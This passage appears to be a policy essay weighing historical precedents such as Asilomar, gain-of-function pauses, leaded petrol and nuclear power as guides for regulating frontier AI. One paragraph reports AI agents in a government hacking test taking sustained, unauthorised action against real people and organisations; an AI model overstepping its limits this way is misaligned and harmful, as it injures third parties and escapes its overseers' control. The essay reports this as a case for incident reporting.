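AI researchers have deliberately imitated Asilomar. Blue and Hogan (2024) describe how the Future of Life Institute held an invitation-only conference, published a set of principles for AI, and later called for a pause so that experts could write rules. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* also presents recombinant DNA as a model, and says that people must either shape AI or let it shape them. The strongest form of the lesson is that researchers who see a danger early can stop briefly, write strict rules and relax them as evidence comes in, as biologists did. Enough people doubted this story that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, published a study by Katja Grace on whether it was basically true (MIRI, *New report*, 2015).

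Vermeer thinks the DNA moratorium held because a fairly small group of researchers agreed about the risks. The same approach failed in 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genes. Leading scientists had publicly asked for a moratorium and Chinese regulations forbade the work, yet other researchers who knew about it did not stop him. Vermeer adds that AI companies "promptly ignored" the 2023 call for a pause, as did many of its signatories.

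There are still few leading AI developers, however, so a bigger difference is how long evidence stays valid. Biologists showed that one weak bacterium was safe, and that finding permanently covered about 80% of experiments, whereas a finding about one AI model may not apply to its successor. The closest equivalent to that bacterium is a model whose developer removed dangerous material from its training data. AISI tested this method on open models that work with proteins and found it effective, but warned that further training might undo it, which would be easier than restoring a weakened bacterium's vigour.

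The 2023 letter cited gain-of-function research as an example of dangerous work that society had been able to pause. That pause is evidence that a government can stop research while experts disagree. The comparison is weakest on who must comply. American officials could halt the experiments because they were funding them, whereas AI companies raise their own money and compete with companies abroad. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts that halting the race would require every relevant company and government to take part, and proposes a treaty. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord's point that Soviet spies kept up with the American atomic bomb project despite its secrecy. AI rivals may not even need spies, because they can download a model only months behind the best.

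A much closer parallel with gain-of-function research is that experiments meant to measure a danger can cause it. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Government laboratories that study AI therefore need the kind of incident reporting that biologists asked for and did not get.

Vermeer's comparison leaves out nanomaterials, but they are a good test of Casper and colleagues' case for making companies produce evidence first. The history of nanomaterials supports that case only where companies could not sell without data, and it is least useful for judging whether harm from AI can be undone. Officials who enforced "no data, no market" five years late could still have stopped shipments of a powder, but if they were five months late with an open model, people would already have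 copies.

Thierer argues from the early internet that governments should also allow AI by default. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) extends this argument to powerful open models, which it would restrict only for an unacceptable risk that nobody could reduce at lower cost. It argues that if companies keep their best models closed, everyone else will have to rent AI from a few large firms and trust models they cannot inspect. Developers had already shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. The article also says governments could, if necessary, require outside tests before release, a stricter rule than any American state has adopted.

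The benefits lost to delay do count in favour of that view. But the internet's first users faced no obvious threat to their lives, as Vermeer notes, and its companies could rewrite a harmful feature overnight. The comparison with frontier AI is therefore weakest on reversibility. Vermeer would copy the internet's rules only for AI that poses minimal risk. The later history of Section 230 is also a reason not to rely on legislators to tighten a permissive rule once an industry has grown up around it.

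Governments can act quickly when they already have the power. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The June export-control order against Anthropic came two days after the survey closed, and years earlier than many forecasters would have expected anything like it. The order did not meet the survey's definition, because the models were already on sale.

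### The cases left out

Vermeer chose his four technologies mainly because influential people were already citing them. Recombinant DNA and the early internet are part of this debate because of the same kind of fame, and famous cases are a poor sample. Even if someone had picked four technologies at random and none had caused a disaster, the result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with disasters in as many as 53% of all technologies. A sample of famous cases is worse, because people remember the technologies that caused loud arguments. They are less likely to remember one that did slow damage, and a technology that officials stopped at the start may leave no history at all.

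Adding leaded petrol to the four histories would strengthen the case for caution. American companies began selling it in 1923, and the next year five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning. Sales stopped in 1925 while the Surgeon General called a conference and appointed a committee of experts. The committee examined about 250 men over several months, found no good grounds for a ban and recommended further study, which the industry then largely paid for. Sales resumed in 1926. The United States did not start to phase out leaded petrol until the 1970s, and the last country to sell it for cars, Algeria, stopped in 2021. Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that it had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points.

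The history of leaded gasoline closely resembles that of recombinant DNA, with alarm, a pause, an expert meeting and resumption, but the experts on leaded gasoline were wrong. They looked for signs of poisoning in adults who worked with the fuel, when the larger harm was a small loss of IQ in millions of children. Researchers who test AI models for a few days before release could miss a slow harm in the same way.

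Nuclear power points the other way. Its prospects looked as uncertain to its first regulators as AI's do now, according to *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, published by the Käte Hamburger Kolleg, a German research centre. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close all its reactors, and the last three shut in 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the closures cost the country €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because pollution from the fossil fuels that replaced them killed people. Germany therefore replaced a well-understood technology with a more lethal one. None of the four cases includes a wrongful ban of this kind.

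Nuclear weapons are a counterexample to the idea that rivals will never hold back. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but Vermeer counts only ten that have ever built or acquired one. Inspectors could track uranium and plutonium, which are hard to make and hide. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent for AI, and governments already restrict their export. Vermeer warns that this control would fail if people could build dangerous models on ordinary computers. Training a frontier model still takes enormous data centres, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.
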